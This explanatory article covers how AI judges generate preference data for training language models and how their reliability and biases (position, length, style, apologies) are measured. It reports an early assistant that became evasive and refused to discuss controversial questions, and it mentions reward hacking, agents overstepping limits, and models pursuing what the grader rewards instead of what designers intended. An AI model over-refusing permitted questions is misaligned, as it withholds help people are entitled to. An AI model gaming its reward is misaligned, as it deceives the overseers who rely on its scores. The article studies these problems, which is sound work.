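# How reliable AI judges are at producing preference data for training

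## How a judge's verdict becomes training data

Developers build a chat assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. In post-training, developers train that model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Much of post-training uses preference data, which record that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Paid human raters used to supply these records, but increasingly another language model does, often an earlier version of the model being trained. Developers commonly give this judge a written statement of principles to apply, called a constitution or, at some companies, a specification.

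A language model in this position is an AI judge. Its main attraction is price. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs roughly a dollar or more in 2026, and a single AI preference less than a cent. At those rates, 300,000 comparisons cost about $300,000 from people and under $3,000 from a model. Whether the savings are worthwhile depends on how often the judge is right and which cases it gets wrong, because the new model learns whatever the verdicts reward.

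### Training on human preferences

AI judges fit into an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with few changes. In RLHF, a person writes a prompt, the model produces two answers, and the person marks the better one. The prompt, the answers and the mark make a preference pair. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gathered such pairs. Crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness in one collection and for harmlessness in another, and for the second they tried to bait the model into saying something harmful.

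Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every answer the model tries out, far more than people could supply. The developers therefore train a second model on the pairs. This preference model, or reward model, reads a prompt with one answer and returns a single number, the score. The pairs contain no scores, only winners, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons:

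$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater prefers A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

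Training adjusts the preference model until these probabilities fit the labels. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the rater chose, whether or not the rater chose correctly. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, the training step moves the two scores closer together, and if similar labels keep coming, their order reverses.

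In the last step, the preference model replaces the rater. The model in training, known as the policy, writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The policy therefore learns to produce whatever the raters consistently favoured. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's early crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the assistant trained on their choices often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. A consistent bias in an AI judge would reach the policy in the same way.

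### The Constitutional AI procedure

Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness and had a language model produce every label for harmlessness. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The work dates from 2022 and its largest models had 52 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current model judges. Later schemes are still variations on its procedure.

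The first stage prepared the policy. A model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests. It criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it, repeating this several times. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The judge was used in the second stage.

1. The policy receives a prompt that invites a harmful answer, such as a request for help in getting into a neighbour's wifi, and writes two answers.
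2. A program draws one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks the judge which answer is less harmful, and tells it to favour the one that would come more naturally from someone "wise, ethical, polite and friendly".
3. The judge, typically a plain pretrained model, receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers, laid out as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B). A few solved examples of the same task come first.
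4. The program reads off the probability that the judge assigns to each option as the next piece of text and rescales the two so that they add up to one. If the judge gives (A) a probability of 0.42 and (B) 0.18, the label is 0.70 for A.

This is a soft label, and it uses the same penalty as a human choice, except that each answer is weighted by the probability the judge gave it. For a label of 0.70, the penalty is smallest when the preference model also gives A a probability of 0.70, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. With a plain choice, the penalty keeps shrinking as the difference grows. Soft labels therefore let the judge's confidence, as well as its choice, affect the scores. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from plain ones, but when they let the judge reason in writing first, its probabilities were so extreme that they had to move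 them closer to 0.5.

Each prompt yielded one comparison, for a total of 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335. Anthropic mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human-labelled helpfulness comparisons and trained one preference model on all of them, so the judge supplied about 57 percent of the labels. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF. Direct human input on harmlessness was limited to the principles and the solved examples, and Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". Drawing from 16 principles made the preference model noticeably more robust than using the same principle for every label.

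Crowdworkers found the resulting policy more harmless than policies trained on human labels. It was almost never evasive, although it became preachy with too much training. Part of the gap reflects a change in Anthropic's instructions to crowdworkers. For these tests, Anthropic told them to prefer a thoughtful refusal over an evasive one. The workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction, and the researchers suspect that those labels taught the model trained on them to be evasive.

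### The first direct comparison with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) compared human and AI labels on more equal terms. They trained small policies on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one preference model on the human labels in an existing dataset and another on labels that a much larger model, PaLM 2 L, gave to the same dataset. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer for its position, so the researchers showed PaLM 2 L every pair twice, with the answers in opposite order, and averaged the two verdicts. Human evaluators then ranked the trained policies' outputs. The baseline in the table is the policy before any reinforcement learning, and each figure is the share of comparisons that the first-named policy won.

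| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from a judge of the policy's own size, against baseline | 68% | not tested |
| Small judge scoring live, against baseline | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels in the table is statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, AI labels did clearly better. Evaluators rated 88 percent of answers from the policy trained with AI labels harmless, compared with 76 percent with human labels and 64 percent for the baseline. The authors estimate that AI labels also cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

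The row on the judge of the policy's own size is perhaps the most surprising. That judge agreed with human raters on only 62.7 percent of summary pairs, even though the raters had been confident about those pairs. PaLM 2 L agreed on 78 percent. Yet the policy trained on the weaker judge's labels beat the baseline 68 percent of the time, not significantly worse than the 71 percent for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. A judge can therefore disagree with people on more than a third of the pairs and still produce labels that train a policy people prefer to the baseline.

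This result supports the use of AI labels, within limits. Because a win rate is an average over prompts, it would barely change if the judge erred on one uncommon kind of request. Both trained policies also wrote longer answers than the baseline, and length can sway evaluators. After the researchers corrected for length, the advantage over the baseline remained on the reported tasks, but on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels brought a meaningful improvement. Mixing the two kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone.

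### Other routes from verdict to training signal

A separate preference model is limited because it learns from answers the policy wrote early on, and the policy's later answers look less and less like them. Lee and colleagues call such a preference model stale, so they dropped it and had the judge score each new answer during training. The judge rates an answer from 1 to 10, and the program averages the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. With probabilities of 0.2 on a rating of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, the answer earns 7.1, which the program then rescales to lie between −1 and 1. In a head-to-head test on summaries, evaluators preferred the policy trained this way 60 percent of the time over one trained through a preference model with the same small judge. On helpful dialogue, the policy improved even though the judge was the same model as the starting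 policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also does without a preference model, but it keeps the stored pairs. It puts the policy's own probabilities where the scores stood in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$r_A = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}$$

The fraction compares the probability the current policy assigns to answer A with the probability assigned by a frozen copy from the start of training, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. Fitting the labels therefore changes the policy directly, without a separate round of reinforcement learning. Lambert credits UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference dataset with AI labels, with setting off the spread of DPO, and lists Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, open models from the research institute Ai2, among those trained with it.

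Live scoring has gained ground with algorithms such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each becomes more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the average of the group. The judge can fill in those rewards in several ways, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to write long research reports, gives formulas for three. In the simplest the judge gives each answer one overall score from 0 to 10. It can also compare every pair of answers in the group, so that an answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins; for a group of eight that takes 28 comparisons. Or it can score each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria:

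$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $z_{i,k}$ is the score of answer $i$ on criterion $k$, between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. An answer that fully meets a criterion of weight 5, half meets one of weight 3 and misses one of weight 1 earns 6.5 out of 9, or 0.72. Because each answer competes only with the others in its group, a judge that is too generous to all of them does no harm. Getting the order wrong does: *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, points out that a reversal of rank can reinforce the worse answer and suppress the better one.

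Rubrics became popular because reinforcement learning succeeded on mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Most requests can't be checked this way, but a rubric breaks the vague question of whether an answer is good into smaller ones that a judge can settle more easily. It also shows what the score is based on. By contrast, *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, criticizes Bradley-Terry reward models as black boxes that invite reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure.

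A model often writes the rubric too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model receives a question with a reference answer and sorts its criteria into four classes. These range from essential facts, whose omission invalidates a response, to optional touches of style, and include a separate class for common mistakes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes the drawback that training then depends strongly on the quality of whatever checks the responses. When a model writes the rubric, models have to judge correctly both what to look for and whether the response has it.

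### What laboratories disclose

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors, differs a good deal from the 16 principles of 2022. It explains its reasons at length, keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases, and otherwise asks for judgement. According to the announcement, Claude uses the document to construct several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can be used to train future versions of Claude. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, told an audience at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself, that creating and grading training data is a more important use of a constitution than giving it to a model as instructions. The announcement does not say how many rankings Claude produced, how it was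 asked for them, or how often they are right.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company described in a March 2026 post as a target for training and evaluating its models. That description doesn't specify how much of the grading an AI judge does.

Developers of open models disclose more. DeepSeek's report on its latest generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that the company dropped conventional preference models. For tasks that a program cannot check, it prepares rubric-guided data and uses a generative reward model, meaning a judge that writes out an assessment instead of returning only a number. The policy itself is the judge, so the same network answers and grades. Reinforcement learning improves both skills together, with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scoring "highly robust" but gives no accuracy figure. The company trains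 specialist models for different domains in this way and then has the final model learn from them, so a judge's errors can reach the final model through the specialists.

NVIDIA uses separate models as judge and policy. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as a judge using reinforcement learning. Given a conversation and two candidate answers, the judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks the pair. NVIDIA trained it on every pair in both orders so that it would not favour an answer because of its position. The successor project, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses the same kind of judge during policy training to compare all pairs of answers to each prompt, and adds a bonus for concise answers that are good enough.

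In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI combines fixed rules, trained reward models and generative judges to produce the reward, reasoning that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. It also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style.

These accounts are incomplete. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Qwen3, among others, but notes that the documentation is often partial. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, while academic studies mostly find that AI labels perform about as well. Both may be true if the academic tests don't measure the benefits laboratories get from human labels, but no published study settles the question.

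### Where errors enter

Errors can enter the data before the judge has done anything. The judge can choose only between the answers it receives, so if the policy gives two bad answers to the wifi request, even a correct verdict rewards a bad answer. The judge's instructions can also introduce errors. A randomly drawn principle may have little to do with the request, and a rubric written by a model may omit the one criterion that matters.

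A judge's wrong verdicts can be random or systematic. If a judge randomly picks the worse answer in one clear-cut pair out of five, the average label for the better answer is still 0.8, so the preference model ranks that answer first, but by a smaller margin. Systematic errors recur in the same direction on the same kind of case, and collecting more labels from the same judge only reinforces them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but a lot of bias. If so, AI judges are prone to the kind of error that is harder to remove. An overconfident soft label also makes the score difference too large, even when the judge picks the right answer.

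A preference model learns a general rule from the judge's labels so that it can score answers no judge has seen, and a recurring error in the labels becomes part of that rule. Reinforcement learning then searches for whatever scores well under the rule. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that this search can amplify even small systematic biases. In the extreme case, a model learns to pursue what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended, which researchers at OpenAI call reward-seeking. The trained model may also become a judge itself, at DeepSeek within the same training run and at Anthropic for later versions of Claude, and any bias it has picked up can then affect the labels it gives.

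## How a judge's reliability is measured, and its general biases

Researchers must measure how often a judge errs, and in which direction, before they can trace its errors into a trained model. They compare its verdicts with reference labels, human raters' choices, other judges' verdicts, and its own earlier verdicts on the same pairs. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

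### Four tests of a judge

The most direct test is accuracy. Researchers collect pairs of answers, each with a trusted verdict called a reference label, and count how often the judge picks the same answer. The labels may come from experts, ordinary raters or a stronger model. In mathematics and code, a program can often supply them by checking the answers. A judge that guesses at random scores 50 percent on average with pairs, and 25 percent on tests that offer four answers.

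Agreement with human raters is calculated the same way, but the labels record what people preferred, which may not be what was correct. Lee and colleagues converted each soft label into a single choice and measured how often it matched the human choice. On this measure, a judge that gives the human's preferred response a probability of 0.51 scores as well as one that gives it 0.99.

Comparing judges with each other needs no human labels, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text. JEV gave one label a probability of 100% on 2,332 items, and about 50 of those labels were wrong according to the reference labels. The two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items, so checking JEV against GPT-6, a much stronger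 model, would have exposed almost none of those errors.

The last test is consistency, which can be checked without reference labels. If two answers swap places and the judge still picks whichever comes first, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong. Asking the same question twice in the same order is a weaker check, since a biased judge can pass it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B was among the steadiest on repetition, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it picked the same position about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge. Some judges fail even the weaker check. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, reran GPT-4 Turbo on identical inputs with its randomness setting at zero, 5.7 percent of its verdicts changed.

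### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often simply because one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 answers as harmful or harmless, with these results:

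| | Person: harmful | Person: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 1 | 6 |
| Judge: harmless | 4 | 89 |

If a person and a judge each label the same 100 answers as harmful or harmless, they might agree on 90. The person calls 5 percent harmful and the judge 7 percent, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.05 × 0.07 + 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.12. This low value is appropriate, since the judge found only one of the five answers the person called harmful. A judge that called every answer harmless would agree with the person 95 percent of the time and get a kappa of zero. If both raters had called half of the answers harmful, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

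Kappa can also be too harsh when one label is very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation. On two rare types it scored slightly below zero despite high raw agreement, because a few disagreements on a handful of cases determined the score. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports alternatives such as PABAK, which sets chance agreement at one half when there are two labels. But PABAK would give 0.8 to the judge in the table, which missed four out of five harmful answers, so the full table is more informative than any single number when labels are lopsided.

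Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem. If researchers shuffle the order of the answers, each position wins about half the time, and kappa is about twice the accuracy, minus one. But Norman and colleagues found that judges with 85 percent accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with expert verdicts, had a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but with that much chance agreement, 85 percent accuracy would still give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the remaining gap, because the accuracy figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie.

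Kappa between judges can be low even when their overall results look alike. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The judges ranked the models that wrote the summaries in broadly similar order, but kappa between any two judges was only 0.29 to 0.52 on individual comparisons, which are what training uses.

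### Calibration

Soft labels also require a judge to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Among pairs where it gives answer A a 0.7 probability of being better, A should be better in 70 percent. To check this, researchers group verdicts by probability and compare each group's average probability with the share of pairs in which A was better.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares a judge's probabilities that option A is better with how often A was better, using 490 pairs and two methods of getting the probabilities. The first method reads off the probability the judge assigns to each option, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI. In the group of pairs where this probability averaged 0.98 for A, A was better in only 61 percent. The second method asks the judge to state a probability. In the group where the stated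 probability averaged 0.88, A was better in 76 percent. Across all groups, the average gap between the probability and the actual frequency was 0.27 for the first method and 0.12 for the second.

Errors of this size matter in training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.98 pushes the two answers' scores toward a difference of 3.9, whereas 0.61 would justify a difference of about 0.45. The size of the error depends on the judge. Anthropic's judge was a plain pretrained model, so its labels may have been better or worse than these.

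### Early evidence

Anthropic's case for AI labels in 2022 began with a test of how often models picked the better of two replies. Bai and colleagues used 438 conversations, each ending in a pair of replies that Anthropic researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They took 221 conversations from an earlier project, but models already picked the better reply in well over 90 percent of those, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. These were mostly subtle tests of harmlessness, including cases where an evasive reply was worse than a harmless and helpful one.

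Letting the judge reason in writing before it answered improved the larger models significantly, and averaging over five separate pieces of reasoning improved them a little further. The trend across model sizes led the researchers to expect that models above 52 billion parameters would compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The test was narrow, however. The reference labels were the researchers' own rankings, and with 217 items, a judge that scores 80 percent has a margin of error of about five points either way.

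Lee and colleagues tested agreement on a larger scale, with 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each task. Their large judge agreed with the human labels on 78 percent of the summary pairs, but this probably overstates its reliability, since they had kept only pairs on which the human raters were confident. Having the judge write out its reasoning also improved agreement on every task, while detailed instructions and solved examples improved it only on some.

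More recent work shows that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small judges a question, a reference solution and a student's answer, and compared one-word verdicts with reasoned ones. On general questions, reasoning helped 8 of 13 judges, including Qwen3-4B, which rose from 71 to 95 percent on a test of what a pronoun refers to. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 did better without reasoning, but because they had the reference solution, they had little to do except match two numbers. When judges had to work out the answer themselves, Li and colleagues found a large gap in favor of the judge that reasons. GPT-6, which reasons, got 96 percent of logic puzzles right, while JEV, which doesn't, got 68 percent. GPT-6 is also the stronger model, so reasoning may account for only part of that gap.

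### Current benchmarks

Two benchmarks appear in most recent studies. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a chosen with a rejected answer for prompts on chat, reasoning and safety. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Li and colleagues ran 17 judges and preference models on both, using a sample of 1,500 RewardBench pairs. Some of their results:

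| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| Skywork V2 8B (preference model) | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |

RewardBench no longer distinguishes between these models. A preference model with 8 billion parameters beats GPT-6 on it but gets more than a quarter of JudgeBench wrong. Norman and colleagues saw similar reversals. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. High RewardBench scores may not be a good sign for training, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores were associated with worse results.

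Scores also depend on the set-up. GPT-5.4 scored 81 percent on JudgeBench when Norman and colleagues tested it with its built-in reasoning switched off, and 91 percent when Li and colleagues allowed a little reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower in Li and colleagues' test, at 87 percent compared with 96, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. A published accuracy applies to a model with particular instructions, settings and scoring rules, and a developer who changes any of these needs to measure it again.

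Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark with new human prompts, because the original RewardBench had become saturated. Models scored about 20 points lower on the new version on average. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases, most of which set one good answer against three bad ones. On a sample of 100 cases, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 scored 75 percent and the Skywork preference model scored 79 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

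### Cases that remain hard

Judges are bad at checking facts in free text without a source. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 200 general answers, half of which human annotators had marked as containing invented facts. It agreed with the annotators on 56 percent of the answers, close to guessing, though its average confidence was 0.96. It agreed on 69 percent when it checked summaries and had the original document. Li and colleagues did not run GPT-6 on either set.

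Judges also have difficulty with long chains of actions. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on tool calls, the commands an AI agent uses to operate other software. When GPT-5 judged one small model's calls without seeing the correct solution, its agreement with the reference fell from 87 percent on easy tasks to 73 percent on hard ones. When it saw the solution, agreement still fell from 86 to 77 percent.

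A judge's reliability can vary between criteria within a single task, and an average doesn't show this. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three judges assess replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. The judges' overall kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

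Some apparent judge errors are errors in the benchmark's labels. Li and colleagues had a team member re-examine disputed items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. On 240 answers from a factuality benchmark, GPT-6 had 32 errors by the original labels but only 4 by the corrected ones, raising its accuracy from 87 to 98 percent. JudgeBench's labels held up much better. Where JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on that benchmark, the re-examination nearly always supported GPT-6. The quality of the reference labels can now limit how well a test measures strong judges.

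Discarding a judge's uncertain verdicts would remove some of the remaining errors but leave its confident mistakes in the training data. When GPT-6 was at least 90 percent confident, it was wrong only 3.5 percent of the time on RewardBench and 2 percent on JudgeBench. But these mistakes made up 41 and 25 percent of all its errors on the two benchmarks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53 and 68 percent.

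### Order of presentation

AI judges can strongly favour an answer because of its position. Zarei and colleagues adjusted pairs of summaries to nearly equal length, showed each pair in both orders, and required the judge to pick one summary each time. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times in 24 percent of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in up to 53 percent. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, but split evenly, with 25 percent for each position. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary twice in 52 percent of pairs and the second summary twice in 1 percent.

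In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary printed next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the position bias. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the choice when a judge can't find a difference in quality, which fits the observation in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the bias is strongest between answers of similar quality. Their own evidence is indirect, since nobody had rated the summaries' quality, and the affected pairs were hardly more alike in wording or structure than the others.

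Leading models now show much less of this bias, though not uniformly. In the tests by Norman and colleagues on MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split between positions, while GPT-5.4 was 8 points off. In the study by Li and colleagues, the position of the better answer changed GPT-6's accuracy by less than a point. Small judges do worse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B failed to reverse its verdict in 76 percent of swapped pairs. The bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off on MT-Bench, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose the second summary in both orders.

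Judges can also show position bias when they score one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges scored a single text against a rubric, some favoured the scores listed first and others those listed last. The order of the criteria also affected the result.

The standard remedy for position bias is to average the verdicts from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label becomes 0.6. This doubles the number of judgments, and a verdict that depended entirely on position ends up near 0.5, which gives the preference model almost no information about which answer is better. Developers can also drop such pairs, but the remaining pairs tend to be the easy ones.

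In tests by Zarei and colleagues, letting judges declare a tie made their verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings, partly because they called a tie with the summaries in one order and picked a winner in the other. But when judges assessed one criterion at a time, allowing ties and having them first write an analysis of each summary cut inconsistency by 44 to 65 percent. Much of that consistency came from ties, and judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29 percent of cases. They remained least consistent on how informative a summary was, the criterion that depends most on content.

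*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages a judge's verdicts on each pair over both orders and abstains when the result is too uncertain. It uses labelled pairs to set the certainty required to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10 percent, the measured error rate was just under 10 percent. The guarantee that errors stay below the limit depends on new pairs resembling the labelled ones, which may stop being true as a policy's answers change during training.

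### Length

Raters often prefer longer answers because they tend to be more complete, and a model trained on those choices can learn to favour length itself. The measured strength of raters' preference for length varies widely. In the uncontrolled summaries that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer one won 74 percent of decided comparisons, although the gap between winner and loser averaged only 13 or 14 words. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of their 21 judges. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen answers without changing their meaning, the longer version's win rate shifted by less than 2.5 percentage points.

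These results are easier to reconcile if much of the 74 percent reflects content, since a longer summary has room for more facts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant isolated length better, and their result suggests that the bias toward length itself is small, at least on safety questions. Length can still cause problems in training data, because even if longer answers win more often for good reasons, a preference model can learn to reward length when the extra words add nothing.

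Developers can equalise the length of answers before judging them. Zarei and colleagues counted words with a program and had each model revise its summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The summaries being compared then differed by about one word on average, and the longer one won 57 percent of decided comparisons. However, repeated rewriting can change the content, and for many requests a longer answer is better, so a strict limit would remove a legitimate difference.

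### Formatting and style

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness sway preference models and AI judges. The researchers had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared their choices with the majority vote of three people. Models chose the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs. People mostly did too, so this looks more like a shared taste than a fault of the models. On vagueness and jargon, preference models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The AI judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the flattering version in 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

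The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs that the preference models had learned from, when only one of the two answers had a list, that answer won 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. A preference model can learn a much stronger preference from such a modest tendency.

Elaborate presentation can also lead a judge to prefer a wrong answer. Li and colleagues used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same content in several styles. When the wrong answer was written more elaborately, GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8 to 90.1 percent, but JEV's fell from 85.4 to 76.6, and the Skywork preference model scored 70.6 percent. The strongest judges are largely unaffected by style, but the smaller preference models trained on their labels may not be.

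To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the preference models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had the exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, falling most for vagueness and jargon. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, because the retrained models avoided these features more than people did. RewardBench scores barely changed, which means that the benchmark had not measured the biases. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an AI judge in a similar way, partly on verdicts where order, length or format had been varied. The judge's agreement with human labels rose from 69.6 to 76.8 percent, but it reached 75.7 percent without the training stage aimed at these biases.

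### Apologies and other surface cues

Models usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge may treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this with 11 judges. They added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer, for instance ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, and asked which version was safer. The correct verdict is a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version almost every time. Nine of the 11 judges leaned strongly the same way, while one, Command R, leaned strongly against apologies.

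The effect is smaller between answers that differ in substance. When the researchers added apologies to all of one model's answers, that model's win rate rose by up to 15 points. Adding invented citations mostly lowered it, by up to 8 points, and ending with a friendly offer of further help made little difference. The judges all date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may react less. The apology bias matters most for harmlessness labels, where it would lead a judge to reward a policy for apologising and then complying.

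The proposed remedy was a jury, a majority vote of three judges chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions. The jury was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still influenced it. A vote cancels biases only where the judges differ, and most of them reacted to apologies in the same way.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

Human raters also disagree with one another, even on ordinary requests, and they disagree more on moral questions. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, its raters agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, pairs of human raters agreed on 81 percent, excluding ties. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched MT-Bench's human labels in 79 to 85 percent of comparisons, about as often as people match each other.

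*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, treats the reliability of human reviewers as the ceiling for any judge. But a judge that is more accurate than people can agree with them more than they agree with each other. Suppose every rater independently picks the better answer 85 percent of the time. Two raters then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75 percent of pairs, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 85 percent.

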